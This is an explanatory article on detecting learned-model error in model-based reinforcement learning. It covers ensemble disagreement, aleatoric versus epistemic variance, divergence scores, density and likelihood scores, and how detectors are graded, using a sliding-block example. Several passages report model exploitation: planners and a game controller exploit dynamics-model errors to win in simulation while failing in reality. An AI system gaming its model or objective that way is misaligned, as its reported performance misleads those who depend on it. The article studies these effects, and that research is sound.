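# Ensemble disagreement and out-of-distribution scores as detectors of model error in model-based reinforcement learning

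## What is a learned dynamics model, and when is it wrong?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent, such as the controller of a robot arm, acts on its environment, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the result. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also has a dynamics model, a learned function that predicts the environment's next state from the current state and action. The agent can use this model to simulate actions before taking them in the real world, where trials take longer and can damage hardware. But the simulation contains errors, and where they occur is not known in advance.

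### Fitting a model and acting on it

The state $s$ contains enough information about the environment that knowing its earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. A policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a$ in each state. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ according to a probability distribution $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and produces a reward $r$. The tuple $(s, a, r, s')$ is one transition. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The effective horizon of this goal is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps in this example.

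A block sliding on a floor makes a convenient example. Its state is its speed $v$ in metres per second. Once a second the agent gives it a push $u$, and the speed becomes

$$v' = 0.9v + u + \text{noise}.$$

At each step, friction takes away a tenth of the block's speed, the push adds to it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s. Suppose the recorded pushes range from 0 to 0.1 m/s. Repeating the strongest push indefinitely brings the block only to about 1 m/s, so the training data contain speeds from 0 to 1 m/s. The reward at each step is the new speed, so the undiscounted return is roughly the distance covered.

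Engineers fit a dynamics model much as they would fit any regression. They take $N$ recorded transitions and look for the parameters $\theta$ under which the recorded next states are most probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i).$$

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) sets out this classical recipe before criticising it. In its experiments, $p_\theta$ is mostly a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over the next state. For the block, a straight-line fit would recover the 0.9 almost exactly. But people rarely know that the true dynamics are linear, so they use a flexible network, which can predict nearly anything outside the data.

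If the agent has camera images but no speedometer, the model usually compresses each image into a short vector, the latent state, and predicts the next vector. Such a model is usually called a world model, though Zidan, Pan and colleagues note in *World Models* (2026) that reinforcement learning researchers often use the term for any learned transition function with a reward predictor.

There are two common ways to act on a fitted model. In model predictive control, the agent generates many candidate action sequences, runs each through the model, adds up the predicted rewards, takes the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again from the state it reaches. Each run is called a rollout, in which each predicted state becomes the input to the next step, and the number of steps is its horizon. The other way is to train a policy on transitions generated by the model, so the agent doesn't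 need to search when it acts. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) do this in *When to Trust Your Model*, using many short rollouts that branch off from states the agent has visited, because long rollouts become inaccurate.

### Why errors cost more here than in ordinary prediction

A model's average error on held-out data is a fair guide to its error in use when the inputs are similar in both cases, as in rain forecasting, where the forecast doesn't affect the weather. Held-out error is a less reliable guide in planning, because the optimiser selects the states and actions at which the model is queried, and it selects for high predicted return. Plans whose returns the model overestimates are therefore more likely to be chosen, while those it underestimates tend to be rejected, so a good plan may be missed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, calls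 it model exploitation when the policy ends up at unfamiliar states and actions for which the model wrongly predicts successors that lead to higher returns than the real ones.

Even if the model is unbiased, the plan with the highest prediction will tend to be overrated. If 100 plans are equally good and the model's error on each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the plan with the highest prediction will be overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 plans the figure rises to about 3.2, so a more thorough search makes the error worse.

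In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs and scores one point for each time step survived. The controller exploited errors in the model by moving in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed. When the model's samples had little randomness, the controller survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, where random play scored 210. When they added randomness to make the model harder to exploit, the controller's score fell to 918 in the model and rose to 1,092 in the real game.

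The problem persists in current robotics. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) shows a video world model predicting a successful grasp when the real execution fails. A policy trained on such rollouts is rewarded for failed grasps. In a maze example from *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), an imagined path reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while a valid path takes seven.

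Could a good enough model avoid this altogether? For environments with finitely many states and actions, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that it mostly cannot. The paper counts a model as exploitable if there are two policies that the model ranks one way and reality the other. On any rich set of policies, such as the set of all stationary ones, every model is exploitable unless it yields exactly the true ranking or gives all policies the same value. That is a strict standard, since a reversal between two nearly equal policies counts as much as a disaster. The paper therefore also asks when model and reality can never contradict each other by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ on each side. With rewards between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ the largest total variation distance (the greatest difference in the probability of any event) between predicted and true next-state distributions,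 the answer is yes as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the right-hand side is 11 steps, which is a short horizon for a model that is never off by more than one percentage point.

### Three ways to be wrong about a block

Model mismatch is a difference between prediction and reality that is large enough to affect decisions. In the block example, it can come from three sources.

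Suppose somebody kicks the block to 2 m/s. The floor obeys the same rule as before, so without a push the next speed will be about 1.8. But the network has no data beyond 1 m/s, and nothing in its training favours 1.8 over 1.3. This is input novelty, which statisticians call covariate shift. The agent has left the training support, the region that its data cover. Novelty is a reason to suspect a prediction, but it doesn't prove the prediction wrong, since the straight-line fit would have got the kicked block right. Still, novelty and error often occur together. Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data and found that its error grew as later policies moved away from that one, though more slowly when the model had more data. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) groups attempts at a simulated pushing task by how many training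 states lay near the object's starting position. Before any further training, the world model succeeded on 80% of attempts where data were sparse and on all of them where data were dense.

If the floor ices over, the 0.9 becomes 0.99. For a block moving at 0.5 m/s with no push, the model still predicts a next speed of 0.45 m/s, while the actual next speed is 0.495 m/s. The training data include many examples of that speed and push, but the same input now leads to a different outcome. This is called changed dynamics, or concept shift in statistics.

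The third source is the rollout itself, which feeds each prediction back in as the next input, and it requires neither a kick nor ice. Suppose the fitted coefficient is 0.91 instead of 0.90. Starting at 1 m/s with a steady push of 0.1, the model predicts 1.01 for the next step where the true average is 1.00, an error no bigger than the noise. As the rollout continues, the gap widens to 0.07 after ten steps and eventually to 0.11. The imagined block is then moving at 1.11 m/s, outside the training support, so the rollout has produced a novel input on its own. Friction keeps this gap bounded, but not every system does. In an image-prediction example from *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a model with the lowest possible one-step error gets a few details of the second image wrong. It must then predict the third from an image unlike any it was trained on,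 and it gets more details wrong.

### What a detector might be estimating

"The model's error" can mean several things, and a score that follows one of them may miss another.

- **One-step error** is the distance between the model's prediction for a given state and action and the true expected next state. With the coefficient of 0.91 it is 0.01 m/s at a speed of 1.
- **Rollout error** is the distance between the predicted and the true state after $k$ steps of the same actions, 0.07 m/s in the example for $k = 10$.
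- **Error in return** is the predicted return of a policy minus its real return. Over those ten steps the model promises 10.43 m of travel and the floor delivers 10.00.

Error in return is what the agent ultimately cares about, and theory ties it to one-step error only loosely. Janner and colleagues prove that the real return falls short of the predicted one by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma},$$

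where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_m$ bounds the model's expected one-step error (in total variation) on the data-collecting policy's states, and $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds how far the new policy departs from that policy. Put in $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\max} = 1$, $\epsilon_m = 0.01$ and no change of policy at all, and the permitted shortfall is 198. With rewards between 0 and 1 the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is true and of no use.

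Experiments also show that a model can predict better without planning better. Lambert and colleagues took a model trained for a cart-pole balancing task and adjusted only its last layer to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood of held-out transitions. Reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. That was a deliberate attack, but Cheung and He found a milder version in normal training. One extra epoch on the pushing task cut one-step error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. Across the fifteen checkpoints from that point on, error kept falling, but its correlation with success was −0.010. Success barely changed across those checkpoints, and their test could not detect differences below about four points, so the near-zero correlation shows that the gains had run out rather than that one-step error never matters.

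### Scores before the action and scores after it

Some scores can be computed from only the current state, a proposed action and whatever the agent kept from training. Ensemble disagreement is the spread among the next states predicted by several separately trained models. It is meant to reflect epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce, and not aleatoric uncertainty, which is the environment's own randomness. A density score estimates how common the state, or the state and action together, was in the training data. Both scores work on imagined states as well as real ones, so a planner can use them to reject a plan before executing it.

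Other scores can be computed only after the next state is observed. The one-step residual, which some papers call surprise, is the difference between the predicted next state and the observed one. Unlike one-step error, it includes the noise of that particular step. The likelihood score uses the probability density that the model assigned to the observed next state, so a residual of a given size counts for more when the predicted distribution is narrow.

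On the icy floor, at 0.5 m/s with no push, a disagreement or density score computed from speed and push has exactly the same value as on the dry floor, because its inputs are the same. The residual, however, is 0.045 m/s, or four and a half standard deviations of the noise, and a model with the correct noise level assigns the observed speed a likelihood about 25,000 times lower than that of the speed it predicted. But the residual is available only after the agent has acted, and only for the action it took. That delay hardly matters for a block, though it might for a robot at the top of a staircase.

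### Grading a detector

To test a score, researchers collect cases where they know the model's true error and check how well the score identifies those with large errors. They commonly use three measures.

Spearman's rho, or rank correlation, is calculated by ranking the cases by score and by true error, then correlating the two sets of ranks. A rho of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Because rho depends only on order, a score that is always ten times too small can still reach 1. A high rho therefore does not mean that the score can be read as an error in metres per second.

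AUROC requires a cutoff that separates good cases from bad ones, such as counting a case as bad if its error is above 0.05 m/s. AUROC is then the probability that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show how a detector would perform in use.

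To measure how well a detector works, one has to fix a threshold and count alarms in good and bad cases. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that set off the alarm, and it means little without the detection rate, the share of bad cases that do. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a robot that makes ten decisions a second raises about six false alarms a minute. If real mismatch affects one step in a thousand, even a detector that catches every instance will raise about ten false alarms for each true one.

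## How is ensemble disagreement computed and separated from noise?

A single network predicts one speed for the block, and that prediction doesn't show whether training data were plentiful at the block's current speed (as at 0.5 m/s) or absent (as at 3 m/s). An ensemble can show this, because its members should agree where the data constrain them and are free to differ elsewhere. But predictions can also vary because the environment is noisy. To detect model error, a disagreement score has to exclude that noise, and several scores in use don't.

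### Building a probabilistic ensemble

In a probabilistic ensemble, each member is a network that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the next state, which together define a Gaussian distribution. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded transitions. For one transition with a one-dimensional next state $s'$, this loss is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(s,a) + \frac{(s'-\mu(s,a))^2}{2\sigma^2(s,a)}.$$

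The first term grows with the predicted variance, and the second divides the squared error by it. If the predicted mean is off by 0.04 m/s on one observation, the loss on that observation is lowest when $\sigma$ is also 0.04 m/s. Over many similar transitions, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error of the mean, so the network learns the noise level without being given it. But the predicted variance also includes errors in the mean that noise didn't cause.

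Ensemble members have to differ, so engineers start each network from different random weights, shuffle the data differently, or train each network on a bootstrap sample, which is $N$ transitions drawn with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used the first two methods in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Bootstrapping made their results worse, probably because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points. Disagreement between networks that differ only in their starting weights reflects how many different functions fit the same data, while disagreement between bootstrapped networks also reflects how much the fit depends on which data were collected.

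Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five networks, and five remains the usual number. Janner and colleagues train seven and keep the five that predict held-out data best. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) points out that others seem to have copied this practice without giving a reason. Deep ensembles are still the standard baseline. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that they consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks, though by less once the individual networks are well calibrated.

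*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) brought the idea into model-based reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). Its dynamics model consists of five networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample, that predict the change in state. A planner averages predicted reward over simulated paths from all five. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables, PETS matched the performance of Soft Actor-Critic, a strong method without a dynamics model, with an eighth of the data.

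Chua and colleagues also tested the parts of the design separately. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except cart-pole, the simplest. Single probabilistic networks and ensembles without variance outputs did slightly worse, and single networks without variance outputs did worst. Planning therefore benefits from representing both kinds of uncertainty. These results are weaker evidence about detection, because PETS uses its ensemble to average over possible outcomes, not to flag disagreement among the members.

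A year later, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used disagreement itself as the reward for exploration. Their agent gets no reward from the environment, only an internal reward for actions whose outcomes five networks predict differently. This leads it to explore where the model's predictions can improve most.

### Splitting the variance

Think of an ensemble of $M$ members as one forecaster that picks a member at random and then draws a next state from that member's Gaussian. The mean of the forecast is $\bar\mu$, the average of the members' means. A Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ has an average square of $\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2$, so the variance of the forecast is

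$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2)-\bar\mu^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The ensemble's total predictive variance is the mean of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) follows the usual interpretation, in which the first term is noise in the data and the second is disagreement between models. The equation holds for any predicted means and variances, but this interpretation is correct only if the networks have learned the right variances and their means differ where data are missing.

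When the block moves at 0.5 m/s with no push, the five members might predict next speeds of 0.44, 0.45, 0.46, 0.45 and 0.45 m/s, each with a noise variance of 0.0004. The average is 0.45, two members differ from it by 0.01, and the epistemic part is 0.0002/5 = 0.00004. Noise makes up about nine-tenths of the total, 0.00044. At 3 m/s, three times the highest speed in the data, they might predict 2.5, 2.9, 2.7, 2.3 and 3.1 m/s. The average is 2.7, and the epistemic part is 0.40/5 = 0.08, which is 2,000 times larger than at 0.5 m/s. If the noise outputs stay at 0.0004, noise makes up about half a percent of the total.

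The average at 3 m/s happens to be exactly right, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Disagreement measures how far apart the members are, not how far their average is from the truth. The noise estimate at 0.5 m/s is wrong even though data are plentiful there. The block's real noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s and hence a variance of 0.0001, a quarter of what the networks output. Most methods add disagreement and the noise estimate with equal weight, although either can be too large or too small. *CLEAR* (2025), a calibration method, addresses such errors by adjusting the ratio of the two as well as their overall scale.

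### The statistics in use

Published algorithms reduce the ensemble's output to a single score in different ways. When the state has several dimensions, each member $i$ predicts a distribution $p_i$ with mean vector $\mu_i$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$.

Pathak and colleagues use the variance of the means, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert\mu_i-\bar\mu\rVert^2$, which is the epistemic term and nothing else. The maximum pairwise difference,

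$$\max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert,$$

also ignores the predicted noise. It depends entirely on the two most extreme members, so one badly trained network can determine the score, and adding members can only raise it.

The maximum aleatoric score takes the opposite approach,

$$\max_i \lVert\Sigma_i\rVert_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. It contains no disagreement at all. It can flag an unfamiliar state only if the variance outputs happen to rise there, though Lu and colleagues found that in practice it follows the true error fairly well.

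The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the total variance, which includes both disagreement and noise. A patch of floor with a well-known noise variance of 0.08 would therefore get almost the same score as the block at 3 m/s. A simpler method draws one next state from each member and takes the variance of the draws. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2023) explains that this method cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty either. For the block at 0.5 m/s, the expected variance of the draws is 0.00036, of which 0.00032 is noise.

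Other scores compare the members' whole distributions. The variance of log-likelihoods draws a next state $s'$ from one member and computes

$$\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\log p_i(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

If the members have equal noise variances, this score is inversely proportional to the square of that variance, so halving the estimated variance quadruples the score even if the means stay the same. The leave-one-out score picks a member $i$ at random and computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\Vert\, p_{-i})$, where $p_{-i}$ is a single Gaussian fitted to all the others. The KL divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, and is zero when they are identical. This leave-one-out score depends on the gap between the means, the difference in widths, and which member it picks.

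Jensen-type divergences measure how far the members lie from a distribution that combines them. A natural version would compare each member with the whole mixture, but that KL divergence has no closed form and a planner needs the score at every simulated step. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, therefore compare the members in pairs:

$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\Vert p_{ij})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_j\Vert p_{ij})\Big].$$

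$p_{ij}$ is an intermediate Gaussian whose inverse covariance is the average of the two members' inverse covariances. This divergence is called the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence. In one dimension with equal variances, each pair contributes $(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2/8\sigma^2$, so the score is proportional to the epistemic variance divided by the aleatoric variance. The same gap between members' means therefore raises the score less where the predicted noise is high.

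Kim and colleagues use the Jensen–Rényi divergence,

$$H_2\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i H_2(p_i), \qquad H_2(p)=-\log\int p(x)^2\,dx,$$

which is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of its members. It also has a closed form for Gaussians. But when the members have equal variances, it cannot exceed $\log M$, which is 1.61 for five members.

The table shows every score for the block, with the noise variance held at 0.0004 at both speeds. The log-likelihood score uses the ensemble's average prediction as the sampled next state.

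| Statistic | At 0.5 m/s | At 3 m/s | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the means | 0.00004 | 0.08 | disagreement only |
| Maximum pairwise difference | 0.02 | 0.8 | disagreement only |
| Maximum aleatoric | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | predicted noise only |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.021 | 0.28 | both, added |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.004 | 7,000 | disagreement relative to noise |
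| Leave-one-out KL | 0.003 to 0.19 | 2.3 to 4.4 | disagreement relative to noise, and differences in width |
| Geometric Jensen–Shannon | 0.03 | 63 | disagreement relative to noise |
| Jensen–Rényi | 0.05 | 1.61 | disagreement relative to noise, up to a ceiling |

At 3 m/s the Jensen–Rényi score is already at its maximum because the five narrow Gaussians no longer overlap, so moving their means ten times further apart would not change the score.

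### Why the noise has to come out

Removing the noise matters most clearly in exploration. Suppose one patch of floor vibrates, so the block's next speed there has a noise variance of 0.04 however often the agent visits. An agent that seeks high total variance first goes to 3 m/s, where that variance is about 0.08. After enough visits, the members' predictions at that speed converge and the total variance drops below 0.04. From then on the agent chooses the vibrating patch, where it has nothing left to learn. An agent that seeks high variance of the means stops seeking out either condition once it has enough data.

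Pathak and colleagues explain that, with enough samples, every network learns to predict the average of the random outcomes, so their disagreement disappears. Prediction error remains because each new outcome still differs from the average, and an agent that seeks prediction error can get stuck forever watching a television that plays static. They also tried rewarding the variance of the members' prediction errors, which worked significantly worse. Two networks can have the same error while disagreeing. For example, at 3 m/s, the members that predict 2.5 and 2.9 are both off by 0.2 from the true value of 2.7.

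Noise matters more when the goal is to avoid danger. Kim and colleagues use the Jensen–Rényi divergence while their robots gather training data, but switch to the variance of sampled predictions for deployment. An outcome that the model cannot predict is dangerous whether the cause is ignorance or chance. A detector of model error should flag only ignorance, so flagging a vibrating but well-modelled floor would be a false alarm.

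What counts as noise also depends on what the agent measures. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that additional input features can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. If bumps in the floor cause the block's speed to vary, adding the block's position to the state would let a network learn some of the variation that had counted as aleatoric uncertainty.

### Where the split breaks

The noise estimate is hard to train. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the loss function. Its gradient with respect to the mean is $(\mu-s')/\sigma^2$, so each transition influences the mean in proportion to its error divided by the predicted variance. Where the network fits poorly early in training, the predicted variance rises, which weakens the influence of the transitions the network still has to learn.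 If the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 m/s in one region and 0.01 m/s in another, an error of the same size has a hundredth of the influence in the first region.

In their demonstration, a network trained with the loss still fit a nearly noiseless sine wave poorly after ten million updates, whereas a network trained on squared error found the best fit in about a hundred thousand. On a dataset of sliding objects, the network trained with the loss failed to fit a fraction of the transitions and predicted high noise for them. These were the most important transitions because they captured non-trivial physical interactions. Splitting the variance would classify this failure as aleatoric, and if every ensemble member fails in the same way, the variance of the means stays low.

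Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each transition's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, a factor treated as a constant when computing gradients. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the original loss, and setting $\beta=1$ gives the mean the same gradient as under squared error. They recommend $\beta=0.5$, which would reduce the hundredfold difference above to tenfold. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that this loss improves the estimates of both kinds of uncertainty.

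The variance output is also unreliable outside the training support, because no term in the loss controls it there. Chua and colleagues found that it sometimes collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity on unfamiliar states. A collapse inflates any score that divides by the variance, even if the means are close together. To prevent these extremes, they limited the predicted variance to the range it takes on the training data. This protects the planner but removes most of the variation that the maximum aleatoric score could have detected. For the block, whose real noise is the same at every speed, the permitted range would be narrow and the score nearly constant.

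Some recent work also uses the word "ensemble" for a set of samples from a single model. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, train one generative world model that turns random numbers into samples of possible future latent states. They treat a batch of samples as an ensemble and call its variance disagreement. Every sample comes from the same weights, and their analysis shows that the variance estimates the spread of that one model's predictions. For the block at 3 m/s, the equivalent would be to sample repeatedly from a single member, which gives 0.0004 and misses the 0.08.

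The score can still be useful for planning. Feng and colleagues test it on tasks where the goal is out of sight and the agent can resolve the spread by going to look. Their system succeeds up to 22% more often than an earlier world model. However, the score could not distinguish uncertainty that looking would resolve, such as what is in a closed drawer, from randomness, such as a coin toss. It would also be low for a model that is confidently wrong. Methods such as Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network at each prediction, are closer to a real ensemble because each sample uses different effective weights.

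### Can the two uncertainties be disentangled?

Even when training goes well, researchers disagree about whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure separate things. Most of the evidence comes from classification, where entropy replaces variance. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' predictions, and the epistemic part is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus that average entropy. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found the two parts highly correlated on two datasets and concluded that the formulas do not separate them.

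Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, found the same coupling in five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They tested the networks on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% pictures of house numbers. The epistemic estimate rose steadily with the aleatoric one and was not systematically higher for the house numbers. They also note that the epistemic part cannot exceed $\log M$ in an ensemble of $M$ members, so inputs with different degrees of unfamiliarity can get similar scores. The variance of the means has no such ceiling, so this problem affects dynamics models only when they use an entropy-based score.

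Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. If epistemic uncertainty means the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, the entropy-based score only estimates it, possibly very inaccurately. They still consider the score useful for choosing which data to collect next, because it approximates how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

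de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, revised in February 2026, defend part of the distinction. They prove that correlated estimates are not a sign of failure if the true quantities are themselves correlated. The block shows how that can happen. If each member's mean is in effect an average of ten independent observations with a noise variance of 0.0001, the means will vary by about 0.00001. On a floor with four times the noise variance and the same amount of data, they will vary by four times as much, and the members really do have less information about the average outcome.

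De Jong and colleagues prefer to test by changing one uncertainty at a time. They retrain on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate, and randomise between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should change only the aleatoric estimate. The ensembles' epistemic estimates closely followed the amount of data, with correlations above 0.95. But their aleatoric estimates rose as the dataset grew, when they should have stayed level.

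A variant modelled on the regression formula did worse than the entropy-based one because label noise also raised its epistemic estimate (correlation above 0.7). Some of that rise may be legitimate, for the reason the block example illustrates. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, an ensemble trained from scratch and using the entropy-based split passed both tests for epistemic uncertainty but still failed for aleatoric uncertainty.

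There is less evidence from regression, the task dynamics models perform, but it is more encouraging. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* compared ensembles with three other methods and found that ensembles best separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in both regression and classification. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used deep ensembles to forecast El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. The aleatoric estimates helped characterise known patterns in El Niño's predictability for inputs within the training distribution.

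For detecting model error, the epistemic estimate matters more than the noise estimate, and it has been more reliable in these tests. This favours scores computed only from the members' mean predictions, since a poor noise estimate cannot distort them directly.

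## What do likelihood and density scores measure?

Ensemble disagreement requires several models, but likelihood and density scores do not. Papers often call both of them "likelihood", although a likelihood score rates the observed outcome and a density score rates only the input. The log density of a whole transition contains both:

$$\log p(s,a,s') = \underbrace{\log p(s,a)}_{\text{familiarity of the input}} + \underbrace{\log p(s'\mid s,a)}_{\text{predictive likelihood}}.$$

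Predictive likelihood measures how well the model's learned rule predicts the next state, so ice on the floor lowers it but leaves the input density unchanged. A kick to 2 m/s on a dry floor lowers the input density, but the predictive likelihood stays high if the model happens to be the straight-line fit.

### How overestimated noise hides an error

For a Gaussian prediction, the predictive log-likelihood is the training loss with its sign reversed and its constant restored:

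$$\log p(s'\mid s,a) = -\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Overestimating the noise therefore hides errors. The table shows this for three models that all predict 0.45 m/s on the icy floor, where the block's next speed is about 0.495 m/s. The true noise level is 0.01 m/s, and the five networks in the ensemble example predicted a noise level of 0.02 m/s.

| Predicted $\sigma$ (m/s) | Log-likelihood of 0.45 | Log-likelihood of 0.495 | Drop in likelihood |
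|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | −6.4 | 25,000-fold |
| 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 13-fold |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5-fold |

Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the residual exceeds three predicted standard deviations. If the model predicts the correct noise level, the alarm catches about 93% of steps on the ice at this speed, but if the model predicts twice that level, the alarm catches about 7%.

Ordinary training can produce such a model because the predicted variance also accounts for errors in the predicted mean. If a network's mean predictions are off by 0.045 m/s on one patch of floor, it will learn a standard deviation of about 0.046 m/s there.

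### Scoring how familiar an input is

Let $x$ be the input $(s,a)$ written as a vector of $d$ numbers, and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ the recorded inputs. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $x$ lies from the data's mean $m$, relative to their covariance matrix $S$:

$$\sqrt{(x-m)^\top S^{-1}(x-m)}.$$

If the block's recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m/s, a speed of 3 m/s lies 8.7 standard deviations from the mean. The score takes little computation, but $S$ has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries to estimate, which is 210 for 20 variables and 4.7 million for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The score also treats the data as a single elliptical cloud, so if half the recorded speeds were close to 0 m/s and half were close to 1 m/s, a speed of 0.5 m/s would get the best possible score even though it had never occurred.

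Kernel density estimation places a small bump $K$ of width $h$ on every recorded input and averages them:

$$\frac1N\sum_i h^{-d}\,K\big((x-x_i)/h\big).$$

This method can fit a data distribution of any shape, but the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with $d$. If data fill a cube evenly, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them has sides 10% as long as the full cube's in two dimensions and 79% as long in twenty, which is too large to count as a local neighbourhood.

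The nearest-neighbour distance is $\lVert x-x_{(k)}\rVert$, where $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest recorded input to $x$. It doesn't require fitting a distribution, but the agent has to store and search the data, and someone has to choose how to scale quantities with different units, such as speed and force. The score also separates near inputs from far ones less clearly in high dimensions. The standard deviation of the distance between random points in a cube is about 48% of the mean in two dimensions, but only 1% in 3,072, the number of values in a 32×32 colour image. The effect is weaker for real images, which don't fill the cube evenly.

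A normalising flow is a neural network that learns an invertible map $f$ from the data to a standard Gaussian $p_Z$. The density of an input is then

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the Gaussian density at the point where $x$ lands, and the second corrects for how much the map stretches space around $x$. Standard methods need about $d^3$ operations to compute a general determinant, so flows use layers whose matrix of derivatives is triangular, which reduces the determinant to a product of $d$ numbers. A flow can also model predictions. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses a flow as the world model itself and trains it to maximise a predictive likelihood, which doesn't measure how familiar the input is.

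An autoencoder compresses the input with an encoder $E$ and restores it with a decoder $D$. The score is the reconstruction error, $\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2$. This score scales well to images, but it isn't a density. Suppose every recorded push exactly balanced friction, so the push was always a tenth of the speed. A linear autoencoder can compress each pair of speed and push to one number and restore it perfectly. It will also perfectly restore a speed of 3 m/s with a push of 0.3, even though that pair is far outside the data.

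### Foreign data with a higher likelihood

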